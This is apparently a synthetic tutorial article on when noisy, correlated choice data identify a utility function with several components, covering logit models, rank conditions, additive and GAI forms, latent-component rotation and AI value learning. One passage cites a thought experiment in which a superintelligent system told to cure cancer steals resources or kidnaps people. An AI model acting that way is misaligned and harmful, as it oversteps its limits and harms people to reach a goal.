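# Learning a Utility Function with Several Components from Noisy, Correlated Choices: Conditions for Identifiability

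## What is to be learned, and when data identify it

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. Learning one from choices means inferring these numbers from what the person picked. Economists estimate utility functions to forecast how people will travel, work or shop. Researchers in artificial intelligence also estimate them, because a machine with a good estimate of someone's utility function could act for that person in situations where it had no instructions.

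A utility function is hard to learn from choices partly because it usually has several components. People trade these off against each other, so a single choice shows only the balance between them. Choices are also noisy, so the same person may choose differently when given the same offer twice. Collecting more choices resolves some of these difficulties, but some questions about the function cannot be answered with any number of choices. We can often work out which ones before collecting any data.

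### Utility, up to a shift and a scale

Not every set of preferences can be represented by a utility function. For a finite set of options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that together guarantee one: the person can compare any two options (completeness), and if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then they like C at least as much as A (transitivity). The function is not unique, since the numbers 1, 2, 300 represent a ranking of three options just as well as 1, 2, 3. Such a function is called *ordinal* because it represents only the order of the options.

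Knowing only how outcomes rank is not enough to decide under risk. For example, an even gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used choices between lotteries to recover the distances between utilities as well as their order. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. We could also give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok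 at 4. The second scale is related to the first by $u' = 4u + 1$. Every other acceptable scale is related to the first by $u' = au + b$ with $a$ positive, and a utility function that is fixed up to such a change of scale is called *cardinal*.

Choice data cannot determine the scale $a > 0$ or the shift $b$ of the utility function, but this does not affect one person's decisions. Adding $b$ changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount, and multiplying by $a$ scales every difference between options by the same factor. The option with the highest expected utility therefore stays the same, even when the options are lotteries.

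The arbitrary zero and unit of a utility function stop being harmless when we compare utilities between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can agree on every ranking and every lottery even if one thinks a holiday in Cardiff would be wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option. Their choices don't determine whose holiday should count for more, so any method that adds up utilities across people needs an assumption from outside the choices.

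### Components and noise

A *component* is one part of a utility function, such as the value of income or of free time, which combines with the others. The running example here is a person who cares about exactly those two things, and whose utility is a weighted sum:

$$u = w_1 \times \text{income} + w_2 \times \text{free time}.$$

An observer wants to learn the weights. The 2026 paper *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits a similar problem into two tasks: first learn how far each option serves each value, then learn how the person combines the values, for instance as $2x + y$. The income example assumes the first task is done. The paper also requires only that the learned function be equivalent to the person's own, not identical to it, which is all one can reasonably require because the function's shift and scale are free.

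Linking utilities to choices requires an assumed rule, called a *behavioural model*. The most common is the *random utility model*, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility and utility includes a random part: $U_j = v_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $v_j$ is the systematic utility of option $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people draw a scale of values at random and choose the best option on that scale.

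If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (also called type I extreme value, with cumulative distribution $\exp(-\exp(-\varepsilon))$), the result is the *logit model*, as Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) set out in their lecture notes on discrete choice. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of choosing the first has a simple form:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1 - v_2)}}.$$

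A utility difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

The probabilities in this formula do not determine the shift or scale of utility. A constant added to both $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancels, and doubling the utilities and the noise together leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts using the logit model therefore fix the size of the noise by convention and measure utility in units of that noise. A weight of 3 is large only relative to the typical noise in this person's choices.

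Noise in a person's choices helps to identify their utility function. If their choices had no noise, they would accept every trade that had positive value to them, so observing the same trade repeatedly would reveal only the sign of the utility difference. When choices are noisy, how often the person chooses the option with lower utility is evidence of the size of the difference. In the logit model, noise provides the information about size that lotteries provided for von Neumann and Morgenstern. The inference is reliable only to the extent that the assumed shape of the noise is correct.

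### Identification and estimation

As an observer repeats the same offer, the observed frequencies converge on the true choice probabilities, which McFadden calls selection probabilities. Having unlimited data about an offer therefore means knowing one number exactly, the probability that the person accepts it. *Identification* concerns what can be inferred from these probabilities when they are known exactly, while *estimation* concerns how close a finite sample comes to them.

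Under stated assumptions, data of a given kind *identify* a utility function if only one function (setting aside shift and scale) could have produced the probabilities. The function is *partially identified* if unlimited data would narrow the possibilities to a set of functions but not to one. Two functions that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*.

Suppose the person's weights on income and free time are either (3, 2) or (2, 1). These are different preferences, not rescalings of one, because the person needs 1.5 units of free time to make up for a lost unit of income under the first weights and 2 units under the second. Suppose also that every recorded offer is a choice between gaining one unit of income for one fewer unit of free time and leaving things as they are. Accepting raises utility by $3 - 2 = 1$ under the first weights and $2 - 1 = 1$ under the second,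 so the person accepts 73% of the time in either case.

| Offer | Gain under (3, 2) | Gain under (2, 1) | Accepts under (3, 2) | Accepts under (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 income, −1 free time | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| +1 income | 3 | 2 | 95% | 88% |
| +3 income, −5 free time | −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

A million choices of the first kind would be enough to estimate the 73% to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the two weightings would still fit the data equally well. So would (10, 9) and even (1, 0), which gives free time no value, because the data determine only the difference between the weights.

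An offer that changes income alone distinguishes the two weightings, because they predict acceptance rates of 95% and 88%. Under the first weighting, a person still turns down free money one time in twenty, because the noise in a random utility model also has to cover misread questions and wandering attention. In general, the offers have to vary in as many independent directions as there are unknown weights, which is a rank condition on the table of offers.

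The remaining problem is estimation, which enough data can solve. With twenty income-only offers, the expected number of acceptances is about 19 under one weighting and just under 18 under the other, a difference too small to tell the weightings apart reliably. With a hundred offers, the gap between the acceptance rates is seven percentage points and the sampling error is two or three. A few hundred offers would be enough for most purposes.

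Partial identification sometimes leaves a range of possibilities rather than the whole line that the one-for-one trades leave. Suppose everybody in a population has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, and 70% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 70% choose A over C. These choices are compatible with any share from 30% to 60% holding the ranking A, B, C. The share is at most 60% because everybody with that ranking chooses B over C. It is at least 30% because the 70% who prefer A to B and the 60% who prefer B to C must overlap by at least that much. McFadden derives upper bounds of this kind for three options.

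He also notes an observational equivalence that causes trouble in practice. A single person who draws new utilities for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities, each of whom makes one choice. A 73% acceptance rate, for example, can come from one person whose utilities change between choices or from many people whose utilities stay fixed.

### Why good prediction is not enough

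The weightings (3, 2) and (2, 1) forecast one-for-one trades equally well, and perfectly, so a forecaster who will only ever see such trades doesn't need to choose between them. An agent that acts for the person does, because it will eventually meet an offer like the one in the last row of the table, which gives three more units of income for five fewer of free time. The agent should refuse this offer under (3, 2), where it is a loss, $9 - 10 = -1$, but accept it under (2, 1), where it is a gain, $6 - 5 = 1$. The weightings disagree about every offer that gives up between 1.5 and 2 units of free time per unit of income, and the old data contain no such offer.

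A short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows how little a better procedure can help here. Suppose two worlds produce the same distribution of records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records, even a randomized one, has the same chance of each output in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore sum to at most one, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. This remains true with more records of the same kind.

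The bound is for the worst case. An agent with good reason to think that (3, 2) is the more common weighting can do better on average, but that reason can't come from the trades. The paper lists some things that would distinguish the worlds: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible.

A model can fit observed choices perfectly without being able to predict new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example it describes as trivial, an estimator that assigns each action a value equal to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the one-for-one trades, the values are −0.31 for accepting and −1.31 for refusing, which differ by exactly 1 and fit the data perfectly. But the estimator doesn't relate these values to income or free time, so they imply nothing about a new offer. The paper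 adds that observationally equivalent rewards can imply different behaviour once the environment changes (behaviour over time has its own large family of equivalent rewards), and that experiments which change the environment can sometimes restore identification.

An agent does not need to identify everything about a utility function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a criterion for when the data suffice. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be whatever one wants to compute from $R$, such as the best course of action. The data suffice if any two reward functions with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. For example, data on one-for-one trades are enough to determine whether the agent should accept a one-for-one trade, but not whether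 it should accept three for five. The amount of ambiguity an agent can tolerate depends on the decisions it will face, and decreases as its discretion widens.

When the data are insufficient, one can broadly either restrict the preferences under consideration or collect a richer kind of data. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds both approaches in the literature on random utility. Gul and Pesendorfer took the first in 2006, showing that choices under risk determine the distribution of preferences uniquely if everyone maximises expected utility. Such a restriction is easy to state but may be false, and the 2026 paper examines whether uniqueness still holds when people do not maximise expected utility.

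### From revealed preference to value learning

Economists once assumed that people act for pleasure and that utility measures how much pleasure they get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how that view changed. Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should settle for rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. His proposal led to *revealed preference* theory. Economists used the theory but largely rejected the definition, and most now treat a preference as a mental evaluation.

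If preference is choice, nobody can choose against their own preferences, so an observer trying to learn what people want has no errors to allow for. If choice is only evidence of preference, the observer needs some account of how people come to choose against their preferences.

Stuart Russell brought the question into artificial intelligence in 1998 under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. The task is to find an agent's reward function from its behaviour over time. The reward is the utility of a single step, and the total utility is the sum of these rewards, usually discounted. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which already treats non-identification as a central difficulty. They call it degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under each of a large set of reward functions. They suggested picking a reward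 function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The answer then depends on this rule of thumb as well as on the behaviour.

Identifying the utility function became more important with the proposal that AI systems should learn human values. *The Value Learning Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer, with nothing in the task to rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. The paper argues that a system intelligent enough to understand the intention behind the task would not necessarily act on it. People understand what natural selection "intended" sex for, and use contraceptives anyway. Designers would have to build a system that learns in detail what people value and is motivated to act on that knowledge. This argument rests on a thought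 experiment, but the point relevant here also applies to systems that are not superintelligent. The more unusual the plans a system can find, the less they resemble anything in its records of human choice.

The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes this aim from imitation. A system that imitates people can at best match them, while one that has learned what they care about could do better on their behalf than they would themselves. The essay assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and data, even data from people in simulated environments with false memories of their lives so far. Whether the values would then be determined is purely a question of identification.

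One reader objected that a person with different memories might well have different values, so there would be no single function to find. The essay's author replied that one could start from the person as they are now, but agreed that anyone who fully accepts the objection has good reason to give up on the whole framework. The objection is a fair warning about identification results generally, because they all assume that a function exists.

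People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve at a task and tries to infer the reward that person is learning to pursue. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that others can have none.

### When observations depend on one another

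The calculation in the income example treated every choice as an independent draw, but real choices often depend on one another. Two options may share an unrecorded feature that makes their utilities rise and fall together. One person's repeated answers all reflect that person's lasting tastes. A whole group may err in the same direction because an option was missing from everyone's list or because everyone held the same false belief. In a sequence of actions, each step changes what is available at the next. Some of this dependence only means that a sample contains less information than its size suggests, which is an estimation problem. Other dependence changes which utility functions fit the data, and a larger sample then only makes the observer more confident in the wrong function.

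## Specifying the components of a utility function

An observer who puts no restriction on the form of a utility function can learn almost nothing from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more than oranges, but a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else explains the choices just as well, and it implies nothing about what the person will buy tomorrow. Splitting utility into components rules out functions like this. Each way of splitting it assumes that some things don't depend on others, and a person's choices can show that the assumption is false.

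### Sums, interactions and vectors

The simplest form is a weighted sum of known features, $u = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Kx_K$, as in the income and free-time example. In this form, one more unit of a feature adds the same utility however much of it the person already has. It therefore can't represent someone who would sell an hour of free time when they have six hours a day but would refuse the same price when they have only one.

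A weighted sum also needs features whose weights stay constant. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people value many things only as a means to others. For example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu would lower her utility by 10 units. Vaccination is worth 1.2 units to her if it cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, but only 0.6 in a year when it cuts the risk to 14%. An observer who gives "being vaccinated" its own fixed weight will get the second year wrong. The observer can predict both values by giving flu a weight instead, provided they know what Miriam believes about the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner could use such links between means and ends to predict how people value things they have never faced, but offers no experiment.

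An *additive* utility function, $u = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, gives each attribute its own curve, so it can represent the reluctance to sell the last free hour. It still assumes *additive independence*, which means that a given change in one attribute changes utility by the same amount whatever the values of the others. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *Factored Utility*, gives two patterns that violate this assumption. A plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day are complements, because each is worth more with the other. Two outings on the same day are usually substitutes, because a tired traveller would enjoy either but not both. A choice between two coin flips tests the assumption directly. One flip gives both bookings or neither, and the other gives the plane alone or the hotel alone. Each booking has a half chance in both flips,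 so someone with an additive utility function is indifferent between them, but most travellers are not.

Whether an interaction counts against additivity depends on the kind of data. Suppose the utility of a holiday is $\sqrt{\text{beach days} \times \text{cruise days}}$, so that a beach day adds more when there are more cruise days. The logarithm of this function is additive and ranks all holidays with at least some of each kind of day in the same order. Rankings therefore cannot refute additivity here, but lottery choices and choice frequencies can, because they carry information about the size of utility differences. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues use this freedom in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* to find more compact functions for the same ranking.

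Some interactions survive any such change of scale. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, describe a buyer who prefers red for a Ferrari but blue for a Porsche, and also wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one. No single ranking of colours fits this buyer. A *generalized additive* function (GAI, for generalized additive independence, a condition due to Fishburn) can, because it adds up terms for small, possibly overlapping groups of attributes:

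$$u = u_{12}(\text{make}, \text{body}) + u_{23}(\text{body}, \text{seats}).$$

A utility function that adds a term for make and body colour to a term for body colour and seat colour assumes that, for a given body colour, changing the seats adds the same utility in every make of car. This assumption fails for a buyer who wants black seats in a red Ferrari but white seats in a red Porsche. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) represent such assumptions with a graph whose edges connect attributes that interact. They prove that this kind of conditional independence always corresponds to separation in the graph. In this example the graph is make–body–seats, where body colour separates make from seats.

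Some generalized additive functions have no such separation. If plane, hotel and visa interact only in pairs, a line connects every attribute to every other, but the model still requires the extra value of having plane and hotel together to be the same with a visa as without. This condition fails for a trip that requires a visa. A single group that contains every attribute imposes no restriction, so no choice can refute it. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that the GAI family ranges from additive functions to ones with no internal structure.

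All these forms assign each outcome a single number. A *vector of utilities* instead assigns each outcome several numbers, and the person rejects an option only when another beats it on all of them. This assumes only that the person ranks options consistently within each component. Someone who firmly picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$ violates even this assumption, because if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$ on every component, then $x$ must also beat $z$ on every component.

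### When offers determine the weights

Suppose a weighted sum is the right form and the observer knows the features. Offer $j$ changes the features by a vector $\Delta x_j$ and utility by $d_j = w \cdot \Delta x_j$. Solving the logit formula for the utility difference gives $d_j = \log\left(P_j/(1-P_j)\right)$, where $P_j$ is the acceptance probability. Stacking the offers as rows of a matrix $X$ gives

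$$d = Xw.$$

If two weightings $w$ and $w'$ both satisfy this equation, then $X(w - w') = 0$. The weights are therefore unique exactly when $X$ maps only the zero vector to zero, or equivalently, when its rows span all $K$ dimensions. This is the *rank condition*, which the one-for-one trades of income for free time did not satisfy.

Features that add up to a constant violate the condition however many choices the observer collects. For example, the hours of work, travel and everything else in a day always sum to 24. Every row of $X$ then sums to zero, so the weights (1, −2, 4) predict the same choices as (6, 3, 9), which adds 5 to each weight. An agent that only rearranges someone's day can set one weight to zero by convention without affecting its decisions. But if the agent is weighing a treatment that would add years to the person's life, it needs to know the constant added to the weights,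 and has to learn it from offers that change the total number of hours.

Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, meet the same condition with a different kind of data, utilities that people state for whole outcomes. They write a utility function with interacting groups of attributes as a weighted sum of basis functions, and need only as many answers as weights. Four attributes with three values each make 81 outcomes, but if the only interactions are between B and C and between C and D, 17 weights are enough. One is the weight on a constant, which cancels out in every choice, so choices could recover the other 16.

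The estimator combines a person's answers with a prior learned from other people. Including the prior ensures that the equations always have a single solution, which is convenient but can hide a failure of the rank condition, because where the answers contain no information, the estimate comes from the prior alone. It is safer to check the rank of $X$ than to take a single solution as evidence that the condition holds.

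In real data, features are usually correlated, but not perfectly. For example, jobs that pay more tend to leave less free time. Suppose income and free time each have a standard deviation of one across offers, and their correlation is $-\rho$. If most choices are close to 50–50, the standard error of either weight after $n$ choices is about $2/\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}$.

| Correlation | Standard error after 1,000 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
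|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 400 |
| −0.9 | 0.15 | 2,100 |
| −0.99 | 0.45 | 20,100 |
| −0.999 | 1.41 | 200,100 |

At a correlation of −0.99, the rank condition barely holds. After 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.06 for the difference between the weights but 0.9 for their sum. The usual symptom is a model that predicts well but whose separate weights have large standard errors or change a lot when the analyst drops a few records. Reducing the standard error of the income weight to 0.1 would take about 19,000 more ordinary choices, but only 380 additional offers that change income alone by one unit.

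### The zero of each component

The components of a utility function may not be unique even when their sum is. Herin and colleagues give the example $x_1 + x_2 = (x_1 - \alpha) + (x_2 + \alpha)$, which holds for any $\alpha$. One therefore cannot infer from a person's choices how much utility they get from income "in itself", only how much that utility changes when income changes.

A *canonical form* removes the freedom by convention. The textbook's version gives each attribute a local utility of 0 at its worst value and 1 at its best, then multiplies these utilities by weights that sum to one. The weights are easy to misread because they depend on the attributes' ranges as well as the person's preferences. Suppose utility is three times income plus twice free time, and both run from 0 to 4. Income can add up to 12 and free time up to 8, so the canonical weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If free time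 could run from 0 to 12 instead, the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3, even though the person's preferences are the same.

With interacting groups, the parts have much more room to shift. We can add any function of body colour to the buyer's $u_{12}$ and subtract it from $u_{23}$ without changing the utility of any car. Even the list of groups may be unsettled. Herin and colleagues show that

$$(x_1 - x_2)^2 + 2x_1(x_2 + x_3) + x_4 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3 + x_4.$$

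On the left $x_1$ and $x_2$ seem to interact, and on the right they don't.

Fishburn's solution, which *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) builds on, starts from a default outcome and writes the utility of every other outcome in terms of a few key outcomes. If the defaults are a Porsche and black seats, the utility of a red Ferrari with white seats equals the utility of a red Ferrari with black seats, plus that of a red Porsche with white seats, minus that of a red Porsche with black seats. Each term is the utility of a complete car, which a buyer can compare with other cars.

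Herin and colleagues use another convention, the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which requires each term to average zero over each of its attributes. The constant is then the average utility, an attribute's own term is the average utility at each of its values minus that constant, and interactions are whatever remains. In the four-attribute function above, this leaves an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ but none between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

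These averages depend on the distribution they are taken over. If plane and hotel together are worth 10 and either alone is worth nothing, a plane booking adds 5 on average when half of all trips have a hotel, and 9 when 90% do. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) cites tests on synthetic and real data in which the decomposition changed significantly with the choice of distribution. If the data cover few combinations of attributes, even the ANOVA form is not unique. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes this to the geometry of the data rather than to any method. If every Ferrari in the data is red and every Porsche blue, no algorithm can separate the value of the make from the value of the colour. This is the rank condition again, applied to a matrix with a column for each value of each attribute.

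### Finding which attributes interact

A modeler still has to decide which attributes go in which group. Chajewska and Koller automated the search for a grouping. They assumed that a population contains a few types of people, each with its own grouping, and scored each candidate model by how probable it made the data. Their program then added or removed one attribute at a time until the score stopped improving.

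The real data came from 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis clinic in San Francisco, who gave utilities for 22 outcomes that combined features such as the choice of test, Down's syndrome and the loss of a pregnancy. The best models divided the women into three types, and models that grouped the features differently across types scored higher than models that used one grouping for all types. This is some evidence against fitting the same grouping to everybody.

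The synthetic tests suggest caution about the particular groupings. With a single type, the program always found the true structure. It needed utilities from at most two people when the function was additive, and from 100 to 750 people when the function had overlapping groups. It found additive functions quickly largely because the method is built to favor simple models. With two types and only 10 to 100 people, the program always returned one additive type and one type in which everything interacted, regardless of the true structure. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the structure with at most one attribute wrong. Fifty-one women are far too few by this standard, and Chajewska and Koller decline to treat their models as the true structure.

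Other methods limit the size of the groups to make the search easier. Bigot and colleagues prove that a learner can find an approximately correct function from rankings in polynomial time if it knows a fixed bound on group size. Herin and colleagues drop the bound and give every possible group its own term. They fit all the terms to overall ratings at once, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and test the method on synthetic and real data to show that it is practical. However, the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten attributes to over a million for twenty. The penalty also favors small models, so an interaction may be missing because there was too little data to support it. And the method uses ratings, which carry more information than choices if people use the rating scale consistently.

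People seem to handle the problem partly by knowing the form of the utility function in advance. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, told participants about John, who once chose 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over 4 on the beach and 2 on a cruise. His next choice is between 5 days of each and 8 on the beach with 2 on a cruise. If the two are substitutes, with utility $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$ for $A$ beach days and $B$ cruise days, his first choice implies only that $\alpha$ is below 2/3. He should then take 5 and 5 if $\alpha$ is below 1/2, and 8 and 2 if it is above. If they are strict complements, with utility $\min(\alpha A, (1-\alpha)B)$, his first choice implies that $\alpha$ is above 0.4, and he should take 5 and 5 for every such value. His first choice therefore determines the next one only under the second form.

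The experiment had 480 participants and 11 scenarios, each with 16 sets of quantities. Bergen and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the predictions of three forms of utility function: substitutes, complements and Cobb–Douglas, $A^\alpha B^{1-\alpha}$, in which a mixture is best but more of either good still helps. The substitutes form fitted best in all four scenarios designed for it, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.95, and the complements form fitted best in three of its four. But the substitutes form also fitted best in two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios, so there is no sign that people distinguished between the two forms. Simple rules, such as "take the most of whichever good he seems to like", correlated with the answers about as well as the utility models did. The study shows that people use what they know about goods like bicycle frames and wheels, but not how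 a learner could discover the form from choices, because the model received the form as an input.

### Components that nobody has named

Sometimes the observer doesn't know the features at all and has only a record of who chose what. A common approach is to give each option a short list of unknown numbers $z$ and each person a list of unknown weights $w$, and to set utility equal to $w \cdot z$. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace $z$ by $Mz$ and $w$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$, and then

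$$\left((M^{-1})^{\top}w\right) \cdot (Mz) = w^{\top}M^{-1}Mz = w \cdot z.$$

Every utility stays the same, so choices can't show which version is right. Fixing the scale of the components doesn't help much, because $M$ can still be a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching them.

A person might have weights (3, 2) on income and free time. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees (and stretching them to avoid square roots) changes the components to "income plus free time" and "free time minus income", and the weights to (2.5, −0.5). An offer of three more units of income for five fewer of free time changes the new components by −2 and −8, and utility by $-5 + 4 = -1$, the same as under the old components. The choice of components therefore doesn't matter to an agent that uses only the total, even for new offers. It matters when someone wants to use a component alone, for instance to label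 one "safety" and set a minimum for it.

Choices do determine the number of components. A table of utility differences with a row for each person and a column for each offer has rank $K$ if the people's weights and the offers both span $K$ dimensions. But adding people with different weights doesn't determine the axes, because the same $M$ applies to everyone.

To fix them, the observer needs further assumptions and has several to choose from. The most direct is *anchored features*. If the observer knows the true components of $K$ linearly independent options, $M$ must leave all of them unchanged, so $M$ must be the identity matrix.

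*Sparsity* assumes that most options change few components. An offer that changes only income is (1, 0) in the original axes but (1, −1) in the rotated ones. With enough such offers for each component, only the original axes keep all the zeros, although the components' order, signs and scales remain undetermined. If the true components are not sparse, the method will still pick axes, but they will be the wrong ones.

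*Variation across people or settings* helps if we can also assume something about its pattern. Suppose people's two weights are uncorrelated within each of two groups, and their variances are 1 and 1 in the first group and 4 and 1 in the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the weights uncorrelated in the first group but gives them a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Only the original axes, up to order, sign and scale, make the weights uncorrelated in both groups.

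Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use anchoring in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent reports which of two courses of action it prefers overall and which better serves each named value. From these answers, the algorithm learns one set of components for the whole society and a set of weights for each group of like-minded agents. They tested it on simulated agents in two small environments, one about firefighters and one about a car that trades off safety, comfort and reaching its destination.

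In the car world, the learned functions reproduced 91% of the agents' overall preferences in held-out comparisons, against 89% for an earlier algorithm that puts less emphasis on the separate values. The gap was much wider for the components, with 88% against 75% in comparisons about safety. A learner can evidently get the total nearly right and a component badly wrong, as expected from the algebra of rotation. Even the new method reproduced only 75% of the comparisons about comfort. The simulated agents also agreed by design about what each value means, so human answers to "which is safer?" would be a less reliable way to identify the safety component.

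### Values that people do not trade off

Every form with a single total assumes that people can always weigh one component against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no common scale. In their example, a person can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. They call this a preferential gap. If the options were equally good, an extra £100 for moving would make the person prefer to move, but in a preferential gap it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

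One option is to learn a vector of utilities instead of a single utility. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulate a person with two utilities who may keep both options when each is better in one respect. The person picks an option with utilities (9.47, 3.05) over one with (7.25, 1.79), but keeps both when the alternative is (9.1, 8.88). A statistical model recovered the shape of both utilities from 100 such choices.

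Answers of the form "I can't choose" also limit how the components can be rotated. An option at (2, 1.5) is better than one at (1, 1) on both components. In the rotated axes, the options are at (3.5, −0.5) and (2, 0), and neither is better on both. The original description therefore predicts that the person chooses the first option, while the rotated one predicts "I can't choose". However, the observer can no longer recover the components' scales. Benavoli and colleagues note that the data determine the utilities only up to increasing transformations, which leaves no rate of exchange between them.

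Sometimes the data determine even less. For example, if four options have utilities (4, 3), (3, 4), (2, 1) and (1, 2), swapping the two numbers within each of the last two leaves every option beating the same others. Choices therefore can't show whether the component that favours the first option over the second also favours the third over the fourth. In the simulation, assuming that similar options have similar utilities can help to match the components across the two pairs. A utility vector also doesn't determine what an agent should do at a preferential gap, so the agent has to ask the person or follow some further rule.

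Most datasets don't allow "I can't choose" as an answer. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who, when forced to choose, weighs the two utilities with a weight drawn afresh each time. This person's choices look noisy even if they are perfectly consistent within each component. When the components are known, an observer who models the noise correctly can still infer the average weight from forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that aligning language models by making people pick one of two answers is fundamentally flawed therefore seems too strong. The noise is unusual, though, because its size depends on the offer. Suppose the weight on the first utility averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An offer that changes the utilities by +3 and −2 has an average weighted gain of 0.5, and the person accepts it about 84% of the time. An offer of +1 and 0 has the same average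 gain, but they accept it every time. An observer who assumed the same amount of noise in both offers would wrongly conclude that the second was worth far more.

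## Choosing a model of noise in choices

People are inconsistent enough that an observer needs to model the noise in their choices. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%. If consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question twice, and errors on the two occasions are independent, people pick the option they prefer roughly 85–92% of the time.

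### What frequencies add to a ranking

Someone who always picks coffee over tea and tea over water reveals only the order of their preferences. If they instead pick coffee over tea 82% of the time and tea over water 99.9% of the time, the logit model also gives the sizes of the gaps. In that model a utility difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so coffee is 1.5 above tea and tea is 6.9 above water, which makes the gap between tea and water 4.6 times the gap between coffee and tea.

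That ratio depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed instead, as in the *probit model*, the same frequencies imply that the gap is only 3.4 times as large. The logit model can also underestimate large differences in utility if the person answers one question in fifty at random. No frequency can then exceed 99%, so the observer will never infer a difference above 4.6, however much the person dislikes water.

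Logit and probit differ mainly for choices that are nearly certain. Choice frequencies of 60% and 82%, for example, imply utility differences in a ratio of 3.7 under logit and 3.6 under probit. Utility differences inferred from choices in this middle range are therefore more reliable than large differences inferred from choices that people almost always make the same way.

### Separating the scale of utility from the size of the noise

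Because doubling utilities and noise together changes no choice probability, a frequency of 82% could come from a strong preference and careless choices or from a weak preference and careful ones. The logit model can include the size of the noise through its inverse, a *sensitivity* $\alpha$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(v_1 - v_2)}}.$$

Utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 with a sensitivity of 5, for example, predict the same choices as utilities of 0, 6 and 10 with a sensitivity of 0.5.

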